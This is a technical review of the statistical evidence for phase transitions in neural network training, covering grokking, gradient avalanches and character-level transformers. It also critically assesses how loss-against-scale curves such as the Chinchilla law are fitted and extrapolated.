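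The order parameter describes a network's internal activity, not its accuracy. Bi and colleagues give the network sums that it did not see in training and record the 128 numbers that represent each sum just before the output. They then find the directions in which these numbers vary most, and compare the five strongest with the rest:

$$m = \ln\frac{\text{share of the variance in the top 5 directions}}{\text{share in the other 123}}$$

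$m$ is 0 when the top five directions hold half the variance and 4.6 when they hold 99%. It is higher in a network that has learned the rule because the network's activity is concentrated in a few directions. $m$ is a better choice than test accuracy because accuracy is what we are trying to explain.

Each combination of $p$ and $f$ has 50 training runs that differ in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. For each run, $m$ is an average over the last 40 logged checkpoints. The first sweep covered 13 primes and 10 fractions, and a second covered the boundary in more detail.

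| | First sweep | Finer sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Estimated boundary | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossing points | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of growing fluctuations | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest cumulant, extrapolated to infinite $p$ | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

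The change in $m$ becomes steeper as $p$ grows, which can be seen without fitting or rescaling the data. We need the other measures in the table to judge whether it would keep getting steeper at larger $p$.

### Where the curves cross

The Binder cumulant is a standard way to locate a transition:

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}$$

The angle brackets denote averages, here over the 50 runs. For a magnet, $m$ is the magnetisation. In the disordered phase, $m$ follows a bell curve around zero and $U$ approaches 0. Deep in the ordered phase, $m$ has nearly the same magnitude every time and $U$ approaches 2/3, as *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) explains. At a continuous transition, the curves of $U$ for different sizes cross near a common point. According to *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction*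 (2026), the lack of a common crossing may indicate a crossover.

The method can work for learning systems. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) applies it to a simple linear network that learns from another network. Theory predicts the step size at which learning breaks down for this network, and the cumulants for different sizes cross at a single point.

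Crossings are weaker evidence in the grokking study because its order parameter does not average to zero on either side of the boundary. Bi and colleagues acknowledge this and call their measure "Binder-like". If $m$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$U = \frac{2}{3}\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\right)^{-2}$$

$U$ is near 2/3 wherever the runs agree closely, whether they have memorised the examples or learned the rule. It dips only near the boundary, where the runs disagree. The curves for two primes can easily cross without a transition. For example, if the dip for the larger prime is deeper and narrower, the curves cross once on each side.

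Bi and colleagues argue that a shared crossing is still meaningful if $m$ follows a finite-size scaling law. That assumption needs to be tested separately, and their attempt to collapse the curves for all primes onto one was inconclusive. Their estimates of the exponent $1/\nu$, which sets how fast the transition narrows, ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which pair of primes they used.

The two estimates of the boundary, 0.390 and 0.418, differ by more than the spread of crossings in the finer sweep. The contradiction is not serious, because the first sweep had no fractions between 0.40 and 0.50 and so could not place a crossing at 0.418 accurately. The estimate also depends on which crossings are included. The main estimate uses only the "dominant branch", and an earlier summary of the same sweep gives 0.411. Crossings also drift with size at genuine transitions, as *1/9 Magnetization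 Plateau in a Classical Kagome Ising Ferromagnet* (2026) describes for a magnetic model. A drift of 0.03 could easily go unnoticed in the first sweep, so its "no significant drift" result is weak evidence of a fixed boundary.

### Do the fluctuations keep growing?

The AIC differences compare two descriptions of how the highest susceptibility changes with $p$. One is a power law, $ap^{c}$, which grows without limit. The other is $a(1-e^{-bp})$, which levels off and represents a crossover. AIC, the Akaike information criterion, rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Since both formulas have two parameters, only the fit matters:

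$$\Delta\mathrm{AIC} = n\ln\frac{\text{squared error of the levelling curve}}{\text{squared error of the power law}}$$

With one peak per prime, the difference of 11.4 means that the levelling curve had 2.4 times the squared error of the power law. In the finer sweep, the difference of 16.8 means that it had 16 times the squared error, which is a large gap but comes from only six points. Four of the six primes were also in the first sweep, so the finer sweep added only two new sizes, 307 and 397.

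It is also easy to fit the data better than the rival formula does. That formula starts at zero and bends downwards everywhere, so it can never rise faster than in proportion to $p$. Between $p = 149$ and $p = 397$, it can grow at most 2.7-fold. If the peak grew as $p^2$ over this range, the peak would rise about sevenfold and the power law would fit much better, even if the growth stopped at $p = 1{,}000$.

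Many crossovers behave in just this way. Fluctuations grow as a power law while the system is smaller than the distance over which its parts are correlated, and level off once it is larger. A fairer rival would be

$$\chi_{\max} = \frac{ap^{c}}{1+(p/p_0)^{c}}$$

which follows a power law well below $p_0$ and flattens above it. The pure power law is the special case in which $p_0$ is infinite. The most useful result would be a lower limit on $p_0$. With primes up to 397, the data may be unable to rule out a value of 1,000. Bi and colleagues say themselves that they tested only a simple form of levelling off.

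Their definition of susceptibility is also a problem. They multiply the variance by the number of seeds, which is always 50, whereas physicists multiply by the system size $N$. Their $\chi$ can therefore grow only if the variance itself grows. But the variance doesn't normally grow with system size at a phase transition. It levels off at an ordinary first-order transition, where $N\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$ grows in proportion to $N$, and it usually falls at a continuous one.

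One possible reason is that $m$ is a logarithm with no upper limit. If half the runs learn the rule and half don't, and the average $m$ of the two groups differs by $\Delta$, the variance is at least $\Delta^2/4$. If $\Delta$ doubled from the smallest prime to the largest, the peak variance would quadruple, even if the same fraction of runs learned the rule. Dividing the variance by $\Delta^2$ would remove this effect.

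The estimates are also noisy. A variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20% if the values are normally distributed, and more if there are outliers. All 50 runs for a given $p$ and $f$ share one random choice of training examples, so an unusual choice would affect all of them. Repeating the sweep with several such choices would show how much this matters.

### The limit on training time

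Every run stops after at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples. At $f = 0.4$, a network trains on each example up to about 18,000 times when $p = 53$, but only about 320 times when $p = 397$. Some runs with larger primes that seem to have failed may therefore only be slow.

An experiment on a different control parameter suggests that this risk is real. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the overall size of a network's weights, the weight norm, fixed throughout training. The networks grokked at every norm tested. In normal training, grokking occurs at nearly the same norm each time, which some earlier studies had treated as a threshold. Raising the norm by a tenth of this usual value roughly doubled the time required to grok. Under a fixed limit on training steps, the slowest networks would have seemed unable to grok.

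Truong and colleagues did not test whether the boundary in $f$ moves in the same way. Repeating the finer sweep with 80,000 and 160,000 steps could check this. If the boundary kept moving to lower fractions, it would separate fast from slow learning and would not be a property of the final state.

The meaning of an infinite $p$ is also unclear for these networks, since their width stays at 128. Bi and colleagues expect the network's capacity to start to matter at much larger primes. In a theory of the infinite limit, the width would probably have to grow with $p$.

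### Which kind of transition?

If there is a transition, it is unclear whether it is first-order or continuous. At a first-order transition the two phases coexist, so runs near the boundary should fall into two groups and the cumulant should develop a deep minimum. The first sweep gave an extrapolated minimum close to zero, which suggests a continuous transition. The finer sweep gave −0.67, which suggests a first-order one, but the distributions of $m$ for the two largest primes each had one peak instead of the two expected at a first-order transition.

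Negative cumulants are not enough to establish whether a transition is first-order or continuous. *The SU(N) Heisenberg model on the square lattice* (2008) reports slightly negative cumulants at a magnetic transition that was almost certainly continuous. The dip in that model stopped deepening as the system grew, whereas at a first-order transition it would normally have become much deeper. In the grokking study, only the two largest primes have negative minima, which is too few to tell which pattern they follow.

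With 50 runs, a single outlier can also make the cumulant negative. If 49 runs have $m = 1$ and one has $m = 4$, then $U = -0.20$. Bi and colleagues treat the result cautiously for a similar reason and check what happens when they trim the most extreme runs.

One of the tests for two groups could miss the mixture most likely to produce a negative $U$, because it requires a wide gap with similar numbers of runs on each side. If runs have either $m = 0$ or some fixed positive value, $U$ is negative only when fewer than a third are in the higher group. Two equal groups would give $U = +1/3$. A second test, which smooths the distribution and looks for separate peaks, does not require balance and also found only one peak. Several hundred runs at $p = 397$ would make it easier to tell whether there are two groups.

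Subtraction and multiplication gave similar results in the first sweep, with AIC differences of 9.2 and 8.7, so the pattern is not limited to addition. The study provides good evidence that the boundary sharpens between $p = 53$ and $p = 397$, but it does not yet rule out a crossover that levels off at larger sizes.

### A test of the jump in time

In a later paper, *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network on the same kind of addition and recorded when each run first reached 50% test accuracy. Across 350 runs with seven different moduli $p$, the spread of these times relative to their average fell roughly as $p^{-0.71}$, so a fourfold increase in $p$ would make the relative spread about 2.7 times smaller.

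This is useful evidence that grokking becomes more predictable in larger tasks, but averaging alone could have a similar effect. If the grokking time depended on the sum of many small independent influences, its relative spread would fall as one over the square root of their number. The spread would scale as $p^{-0.5}$ with one influence per possible answer and as $p^{-1}$ with one per training example. The measured exponent lies between −0.5 and −1. Chen and colleagues did not compare their results with a smooth alternative of this kind.

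They also estimated the exponent using the renormalisation group, a method from physics that merges neighbouring parts of a system and follows how their interactions change. Neurons in a layer have no natural neighbours, so they first arranged the neurons in a line by interaction strength. This gave $\nu = 1.444$, close to the directly measured 1.40, and four other exponents agreed to within 10%.

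The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The calculation relies on fitting six coefficients to 65 measurements, but five of those measurements carry about 97% of the total weight. The direct estimates for three of the exponents come from different stretches of training. Fluctuations in the order parameter peak at epoch 118 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), well before accuracy rises fastest at epoch 145. In a small system, two signs of the same transition can appear at different points, but they should move closer together as the system grows. This would be worth checking across the seven moduli.

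### Avalanches made from gradients

Another approach is to look for avalanches in the gradient, the list of numbers the training software uses to adjust each parameter. In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026), Wang reports that a change in how these avalanches scale with network size coincides with a sudden improvement in performance. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) extends the result to modular addition.

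The avalanches do not occur in the network itself. Wang creates them with a procedure based on a model of earthquakes:

1. Assign each of the network's $N$ parameters to a point on a random graph, in which points have four neighbours on average. The links do not follow the connections of the network.
2. Set a threshold at the 90th percentile of the gradient's absolute values.
3. Let every point above the threshold keep 70% of its value and divide the other 30% equally among its neighbours.
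4. Repeat the third step until no point is above the threshold, or until 20 steps have passed.

The size $s$ of an avalanche is the total number of times that points pass on part of their value. Wang then fits the largest avalanches across networks of different sizes with

$$s_{\max} \propto N^{D}$$

A network with ten times as many parameters has avalanches ten times as large if $D$ is 1, and about sixteen times as large if $D$ is 1.2. Random gradients with no structure gave the baseline, $D = 0.99$.

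The first paper used networks with 81 to 2,001 parameters that learn XOR, a logical function whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. $D$ rose from 0.90 before the sudden improvement to 1.20 after it. In networks with 6,635 to 115,003 parameters that learn modular addition, $D$ fell from 1.12 to 0.92. The stated error was 0.02 in each case. Wang concludes that grokking is a critical transition at which $D$ passes through 1.

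XOR has only four possible inputs, and the networks trained on all of them, leaving no separate test set. The sudden improvement is therefore not grokking in the usual sense. Wang acknowledges this and regards the setup as a way to isolate the change in the gradients. The case for linking that change to delayed generalisation depends on the modular addition results.

Wang also set aside strict power-law fitting because avalanche sizes in each network span less than 1.5 orders of magnitude. This is reasonable, since the test of Clauset and colleagues would reveal little over so narrow a range. But without that fitting, there is no statistical evidence that the avalanches follow a power-law distribution, so the whole case depends on $D$.

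### What the procedure guarantees

The rules limit what $D$ can be, as a short calculation that is not in either paper shows. The threshold puts a tenth of the parameters above it at the start, so every avalanche has a size of at least $0.1N$. There are at most 20 steps, and no more than $N$ points can be active in each, so the size cannot exceed $20N$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln N$ gives

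$$1-\frac{\ln 10}{\ln N} \;\le\; \frac{\ln s_{\max}}{\ln N} \;\le\; 1+\frac{\ln 20}{\ln N}$$

Because both limits approach 1 as $N$ grows, $D$ must also tend to 1 in very large networks, whatever their gradients. Critical exponents describe an infinite system, so values such as 0.90 and 1.20 can't be critical exponents.

The limits are too loose to rule out these values in the networks tested. In principle, $D$ could stay at 1.2 while the number of parameters grew by a factor of several hundred billion. But the measured exponents already appear to be temporary. For XOR over the whole of training, the average avalanche grew as $N^{1.15}$ and the largest as $N^{1.00}$. These trends cannot both continue, because the average would eventually exceed the maximum.

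The same limits explain several results that seem to support criticality. Near a critical point, the range of avalanche sizes widens as the system grows. Here the smallest possible avalanche grows in proportion to $N$, and the largest is at most 200 times that size. Dividing the sizes by $N$ should therefore make the distributions for different networks roughly match, even without a critical point. For modular addition, Wang found that the cutoff grew as $N^{1.02}$ with an almost perfect fit, which is close to the exponent of 1 that these limits require.

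They also explain why random gradients gave nearly the same $D$ on five kinds of graph. The procedure produces an exponent near 1 by default, so this similarity is weak evidence for Wang's claim that $D$ reflects the gradient's structure rather than the choice of graph.

An exponent of 1 against $N$ means only that avalanches take up the same share of the system at every size. It does not mean that the avalanches are nearly one-dimensional, although both papers suggest this. Physicists usually measure avalanches against the length $L$ of a system, as *Avalanches in the Random Organization Model with long-range interactions* (2026) does. On a square grid, $N = L^2$, so avalanches that cover a fixed share of the grid grow as $L^2$, which is the same as $N^1$.

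### What a shift in D can still show

The change in $D$ is still a measurement that needs explaining. It is easier to interpret as the size of the largest avalanche per parameter, $s_{\max}/N$. The fitted exponents imply the following differences between the smallest and largest networks:

| Task | Stage | $D$ | Change in $s_{\max}/N$ from smallest to largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | Before | 0.90 | 27% lower |
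| XOR | After | 1.20 | 90% higher |
| Modular addition | Before | 1.12 | 41% higher |
| Modular addition | After | 0.92 | 20% lower |

The relationship between network size and avalanches per parameter reverses after the improvement. This could happen without any coordination between parameters. A point that starts at ten times the threshold passes on part of its value seven times before it falls below the threshold, even if it receives nothing from its neighbours. Gradients with a few very large values therefore produce large avalanches. If training concentrates the gradient in a few values, and does so more in large networks than in small ones, $D$ will rise.

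The comparison with random gradients can't separate these explanations, because those gradients lack both the correlations and the extreme values of real ones. A better control is to shuffle the real gradient's values among the parameters, which keeps the extreme values but removes any relationship between particular parameters. If $D$ still shifted, correlations would not be the reason.

Some of the other controls are good. In the XOR study, the procedure rotated the gradients used in training by about 30 degrees. Wang repeated the measurements on copies of the gradients, which left training undisturbed. $D$ changed by at most 0.14 for modular addition and 0.11 for XOR, less than the shift between the two stages, so the procedure does not create the shift by interfering with training. However, the control is too imprecise to confirm exactly when $D$ passes through 1 in modular addition,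 because the two stages lie only 0.12 and 0.08 from 1, both less than 0.14.

Wang also found a similar result with a second prime, 47, and leaving out any one network size did not remove the separation between the stages. In runs that never grokked, $D$ stayed above 1. At epoch 100 it was about 1.75, compared with about 1.02 in runs that later grokked. This gap might give early warning of grokking, but the two groups did not cover the same network widths, and $D$ is calculated from differences between widths. The comparison should be repeated with matched widths.

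Training time is another complication. Grokking occurred anywhere between epoch 29 and epoch 3,000, so Wang aligned the runs at the point where each one grokked. No crossing was visible without this step. The alignment is sensible, but it means comparing networks of different sizes after very different lengths of training. If gradients become more concentrated the longer a network trains, $D$ will reflect differences in training time as well as in size.

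The opposite directions of the shift are also a problem for the theory. Wang suggests that different tasks start on different sides of a shared critical point and are drawn towards it. But in both tasks $D$ crosses 1 and ends up on the other side, and the theory doesn't yet predict which side a new task will start on. A correct prediction for a third task would make the claim much stronger. For now, the shift in $D$ may be a useful marker of sudden learning, but it is weak evidence of a critical point.

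### Simultaneous jumps in a small language model

A third kind of evidence is that several measures change at once. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write like Shakespeare, one character at a time. They ran the training five times and sampled text at regular intervals. They counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

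Between about steps 230 and 250, the average length of correct words began to rise steeply from 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked before collapsing. Two statistical measures changed sharply at the same time, while the loss curve stayed smooth. Hong and Hong argue that so many simultaneous changes cannot be an artefact of one metric and indicate a reorganisation like a phase transition.

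All the measures come from the same text, and most use the same division into correct and incorrect words, so they are less independent than this suggests. One measure is the index of dispersion, the variance of a count divided by its mean. Hong and Hong split the text into windows of 21 words and count the correct and incorrect words in each. The index is 1 when events occur independently at a constant average rate, as in a Poisson distribution. For correct words it started near 1 and ended well below it, while for incorrect words it did the reverse. They regard this "dispersion flip" as a sign of the transition.

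The flip follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that each word is correct with probability $q$, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a window then has a mean of $21q$ and a variance of $21q(1-q)$, so

$$\text{index for correct words} = 1-q, \qquad \text{index for incorrect words} = q$$

As $q$ rises from near 0 to near 1, the first index falls from 1 towards 0 and the second rises from 0 towards 1, however gradually the model improves. A temporary increase in errors would also push the index for correct words back towards 1, as Hong and Hong observed around step 250. The other measure, the distance between the counts and a Poisson distribution, should change along with the index for the same reason.

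The rise in word length is harder to dismiss, and its appearance across five runs suggests that this model goes through a short period of rapid change. But the study tested only one model size, so it can't show whether the change sharpens in larger models, whether fluctuations grow or level off, or whether curves for different sizes cross. It also has no control text made of independently correct and incorrect words, which would have revealed the arithmetic behind the flip. Hong and Hong leave finite-size scaling and the type of transition to future work. Until someone does that work, the results are equally compatible with a crossover or with ordinary growth like that of the epidemic.

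## Can these tests be applied to curves of loss against scale?

These tests cannot be applied directly, because a loss curve consists of measurements at chosen scales, not a sample of event sizes. Suppose a researcher trains four models with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute and measures losses of 3.70, 2.70, 2.20 and 1.95. With 1.95 as the minimum, the maximum-likelihood formula gives an exponent of 4.68. If the researcher trains three more copies of the smallest model, the exponent falls to 3.33, although each model's loss is the same as before. The exponent therefore depends on how many models of each size the researcher trained.

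The other steps of the test are also meaningless for loss curves, so failing it would not be evidence against a scaling law, but each step has a replacement.

| Distribution test | Problem with a loss curve | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing $x_{\min}$ | There is no tail of rare events | A stated fitting range, and a check that the exponent doesn't depend on it |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Shares of models reflect the budget | Residuals (measured minus fitted losses), compared with the spread between repeated runs |
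| Artificial samples from the fitted distribution | The losses are not random draws from a distribution of sizes | Artificial losses made from the fitted curve plus measured noise |
| Rival distributions | They describe frequencies | Rival curves, with allowance for extra parameters |
| No equivalent | | Prediction of larger runs left out of the fit |

### How the standard curve is fitted

The usual formula is the one that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed:

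$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a language model the group trained. Fitting it means choosing the floor $E$ and the four other constants so that the predicted losses are close to the measured ones.

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the standard procedure for fitting these curves. The error for each model is the difference between the logarithms of its predicted and measured losses, so a 1% error counts equally at any loss. A rule called the Huber loss squares errors up to about 0.1% and counts larger ones in proportion to their size, which stops a few failed runs from dominating the fit. No formula gives the best constants directly, so the software starts from thousands of guesses, improves each one until it stops making progress, and keeps the best result.

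Fitting a curve by minimising the Huber loss is the same as maximising the likelihood under a noise distribution with a bell-shaped centre and exponential tails. Analysts can therefore use a likelihood-ratio test on loss curves, as long as the noise has roughly that shape.

### A bend without a change of regime

The four losses at the start of this section all come from one formula, $L = 1.70 + 2.0x^{-0.3}$, where $x$ is the amount of computing. On logarithmic axes, the slope between neighbouring points falls from 0.137 to 0.089 and then to 0.052. No regime has changed. The slope at any point is

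$$-\frac{d\ln L}{d\ln x} = \alpha\,\frac{L-E}{L}$$

so it equals the exponent multiplied by the share of the loss that lies above the floor. That share is 54% for the smallest model and 13% for the largest. A bend is therefore not evidence of a threshold.

Several curves fit these four losses well or fairly well, but they disagree about larger models:

| Curve | Largest error on the four losses | Predicted loss at $x = 10{,}000$ | Predicted loss at $x = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
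|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with floor 1.70 (true) | None | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Power law with floor 1.60 | 0.9% | 1.78 | 1.65 |
| Two straight segments that meet at $x = 27$ | None | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| One straight line | 5.4% | 1.51 | 0.98 |

The straight line has an $R^2$ of 0.96, but its exponent is 0.09 instead of 0.3, and it predicts losses below the floor starting with the next model. The two segments fit perfectly but suggest a break that does not exist. A single run at $x = 10{,}000$ would rule out both fits if repeated runs differ by only about 1%.

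Researchers still fit straight lines with no floor. For example, *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fits one to the best loss at each amount of compute. This can be reasonable over a short range, but the exponent then describes only that range. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the losses of six published models from the Pythia series and found that leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and raised the mean squared error almost tenfold.

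The floor can be hard to estimate. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) left it out because nearly all the fits gave a value close to zero. The exceptions were the fits to losses that the researchers had not smoothed by interpolation, so the estimate depended partly on how they prepared the data.

The direction in which a loss curve bends is more informative than whether it bends. A sum of falling power laws and a floor can only get flatter on logarithmic axes, because the logarithm of such a sum is a convex function of $\ln x$. The Chinchilla law therefore can't produce a curve that gets steeper as one resource grows. If a loss curve steepens by more than the noise, something else has changed, possibly just the training recipe.

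### The replication of the Chinchilla fit

The best-known dispute over a scaling law was about how the curve was fitted, not its shape. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024, *Chinchilla Scaling*) did not have Hoffmann's original data, so they recovered 245 losses from the colours of points in a published chart. They excluded five outliers and refitted the same formula.

| | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ |
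|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

For a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of text, the original constants predict a loss of 2.355 and the new ones 2.372, a difference of 0.7%. The floors, which are the limits that loss approaches with scale, differ by 7%. Two fits can therefore predict nearly the same loss for ordinary models but different limits.

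They can also lead to different training choices. The original constants imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with 20, as their two other methods supported. The refit also gave about 20.

Besiroglu and colleagues turned the Huber loss into a probability distribution and ran a likelihood-ratio test, which rejected the original constants with $p \approx 10^{-16}$. Most of the visible misfit came from rounding. The published paper gave $\beta$ as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which raises the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens and the predicted loss by nearly 2%. The rest arose because the software averaged the errors over the models instead of summing them, and the average was so small that the optimiser stopped too early.

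The same mistake made the original fit look extremely precise. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets how the best model size grows with compute. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and they had probably done fewer than 500. They had measured uncertainty with a bootstrap, which refits the curve to resampled data, but the optimiser had barely moved from its starting point in each refit.

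The replication is not strong evidence about extrapolation. Even with the corrected fit, the best ratio for a run of $10^{26}$ operations could be anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later tested various changes to the analysis and found Hoffmann's advice on the ratio robust. Errors in the floor need not change the advice, because it depends only on how the other two terms compare.

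### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Even with a correct optimiser, very different constants may fit almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei examined four sets of training runs: 123 from the Chinchilla study, 133 from Meta's Llama 3, 149 from Apple and 81 from Delphi, an open set of models. They first fitted the Chinchilla law in the standard way. Then they searched for other constants that fitted at least as well and gave the highest or lowest predicted loss at 300 times the largest computing budget in the data.

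The estimated computing needed to reach a target loss differed between the most extreme of these fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

The factors are so large partly because the curves are nearly flat. In the table of four curves above, the power laws with floors of 1.70 and 1.60 reach a loss of 1.75 at about 219,000 and 21,000 units of computing, a tenfold difference. But at 219,000 units, their predicted losses differ by only 4%. Someone forecasting loss can therefore tolerate more ambiguity than someone estimating the computing needed to reach a given loss.

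Poor optimisation also widened the range. The standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible, so more alternatives qualified, and starting from more initial guesses generally narrowed the range. However, the search for alternatives was not exhaustive, so the true range for each standard fit could be wider.

Mlodozeniec and Frei made ten artificial losses with 2% noise to show that better optimisation isn't always enough. Two fits, both within 1% of the best possible, implied amounts of computing that differed by a factor of 74.6. At 300 times the largest budget, fits this close to the best predicted losses ranging from 0.120 to 0.239.

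The artificial data have no floor, but they have a break where the exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33. At the same budget, the true formula gives a loss of about 0.045, well below the whole range. The fitted law has no term for a break, so the fit accounted for the flattening with a floor. A range of equally good fits therefore covers uncertainty about the constants but not about the formula. It also leaves out the randomness of training, as Mlodozeniec and Frei acknowledge, because each real data point comes from a single run.

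Forecasts can still succeed. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page documenting one of the Delphi models, describes a forecast registered before the largest run in the series. The forecast used 1/300 of that run's compute and came within 0.2% of its final loss. On a curve with a slope of 0.04, a 0.2% error in loss is equivalent to an error of about 5% in compute.

This successful forecast is much stronger evidence for a scaling law than a high $R^2$, because the researchers could not adjust the curve to fit the result. It doesn't contradict the ambiguity that Mlodozeniec and Frei found in the smaller Delphi runs, since a forecast can be right even if the data behind it had not ruled out the alternatives. We also can't tell from one success how often such forecasts fail.

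### Residuals and rival curves

The Chinchilla law assumes that model size and data contribute separately to the loss. This can be checked with four runs, using two model sizes and two amounts of text. If the law is right, the extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for the small model as for the large one. In calculus, the condition is

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial N\,\partial D} = 0$$

This is a particularly useful test because the floor drops out, as do the exact forms of the two other terms.

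*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) estimated this derivative from 404 existing runs, the Farseer data. It was nonzero and mostly negative, which means that larger models gained more from extra text. The Chinchilla law had an $R^2$ of 0.995, but its residuals formed a saddle, a pattern that random noise would not produce. The law overestimated the loss at some corners of the grid and underestimated it at others, by several percent where size and data were most out of balance.

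Their alternative leaves the floor alone but raises the sum of the two other terms to a power. If $u$ stands for that sum, the new law is

$$L = E + u^{k}$$

This is the Chinchilla law when $k = 1$, and the derivative is negative when $k$ is between 0 and 1, as in the data. Videau and colleagues then compared the two laws on larger runs that they had left out of the fit, using both the Farseer data and 134 runs of their own.

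| Runs left out | Chinchilla, average error | With $k$, average error |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer: larger models | 1.48% | 0.47% |
| Farseer: more text | 1.98% | 0.88% |
| Farseer: both (7 runs) | 2.46% | 2.31% |
| Own runs: larger models | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| Own runs: more text | 1.44% | 0.58% |
| Own runs: both (3 runs) | 5.17% | 0.70% |

The additional exponent clearly improves predictions when only one quantity goes beyond the fitted range. The evidence is mixed for runs where both do, which matter most to a forecaster. For those runs, the improvement was large in one data set but based on three runs, and in the other it was smaller than the variation between repeated fits. Extra parameters do not guarantee better predictions. A third law, with more parameters than the other two, often did worse than the Chinchilla law when fitted to the full grids.

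Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the Chinchilla law fits Hoffmann's data relatively poorly. When they fitted a separate curve for each model size, the exponent for data ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, whereas the law requires a single value. They recommend replacing the formula with a small neural network that learns the loss surface, which nearly halved the error on held-out runs. But they chose those runs at random from the whole grid, so the result mostly shows how well the network predicts loss within the range it was trained on, and is little evidence that it could predict the loss of a much larger model.

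They also tested whether the curves are power laws by fitting each one with an exponential, $a + be^{-cx}$, which has the same number of parameters. The power law nearly always had a much smaller squared error. For loss against data, the study reports an error 50 to 100 times smaller, but the average errors printed with its plots imply ratios from about 6 to 390.

Even the largest of these ratios is weak evidence for a power law in particular, because almost any slow, smooth curve would fit better than an exponential across several orders of magnitude. The part of an exponential above its floor falls from 90% to 10% of its starting value while $x$ grows 22-fold, whereas the same fall in a power law with an exponent of 0.3 takes a 1,500-fold increase. The comparison therefore shows only that the decline is slow, much as ruling out an exponential distribution shows only that the tail is heavy.

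Barkeshli and colleagues found that the fitted constants depended on the fitting range in nearly all cases, including Hoffmann's data, and that the constants' confidence intervals did not reflect this. A paper that reports an exponent should also report how it changes when the smallest models are left out.

### Scaling laws with breaks

Some researchers build bends into the formula. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a curve made of several power-law segments with smooth joins. With one break, it is

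$$y = a + bx^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

Here $a$ is the floor and $d$ is the location of the break. The exponent is $c_0$ when $x$ is well below $d$ and $c_0 + c_1$ when $x$ is well above it. $f$ determines how sharp the break is. The exponent goes through the middle 80% of its change while $x$ grows by a factor of $81^f$, which is 81 if $f = 1$ but only 1.6 if $f = 0.1$. So a "break" may be a gradual change across about two orders of magnitude.

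Each break adds three parameters, and Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough segments the formula can fit any smooth curve. A good fit is therefore very weak evidence that a break is real. They relied instead on extrapolation to larger scales, where their formula gave the best predictions on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while no rival was best on more than 14%.

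That is good evidence that a flexible curve can be useful, but not that anyone can foresee a break. In most of the published examples, the data used for fitting already included part of the bend. Many of the tasks also measured benchmark performance, which can bend when the loss doesn't. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the approach to several quantities that vary at once, such as model size, data and training steps.

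The word "broken" also has a weaker meaning. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses it for the sum of two power laws and a floor,

$$L(C) = a + bC^{-c} + eC^{-f}$$

where $C$ is computing and $f$ is now just a second exponent. The term with the larger exponent fades first and leaves the slower one. There is no point at which anything breaks, and with positive coefficients the curve can only flatten. The study notes that even a simplified mathematical model of training needs this form, so a second term doesn't require any unusual event.

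A break beyond the measured range still cannot be predicted. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, point out that a flat stretch can mean either that a model is close to its floor or that a steep improvement is about to begin. Their method, trained on artificial examples, gives a range of predictions instead of a single curve. But they excluded examples in which a falling curve breaks after the last observed point, because such breaks are too hard to predict. The resulting ranges are useful if the present trend continues, but they are not evidence against a sudden change.

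### Why a power-law curve is no sign of criticality

A loss can fall as a power law for reasons that have nothing to do with a critical point, and counting is enough. Suppose that a model estimates the probabilities of a die with $V$ faces from $D$ rolls. The variance of each estimated probability is proportional to $1/D$, and the extra loss depends on the squares of the errors, so for large $D$ it is about

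$$\frac{V-1}{2D}$$

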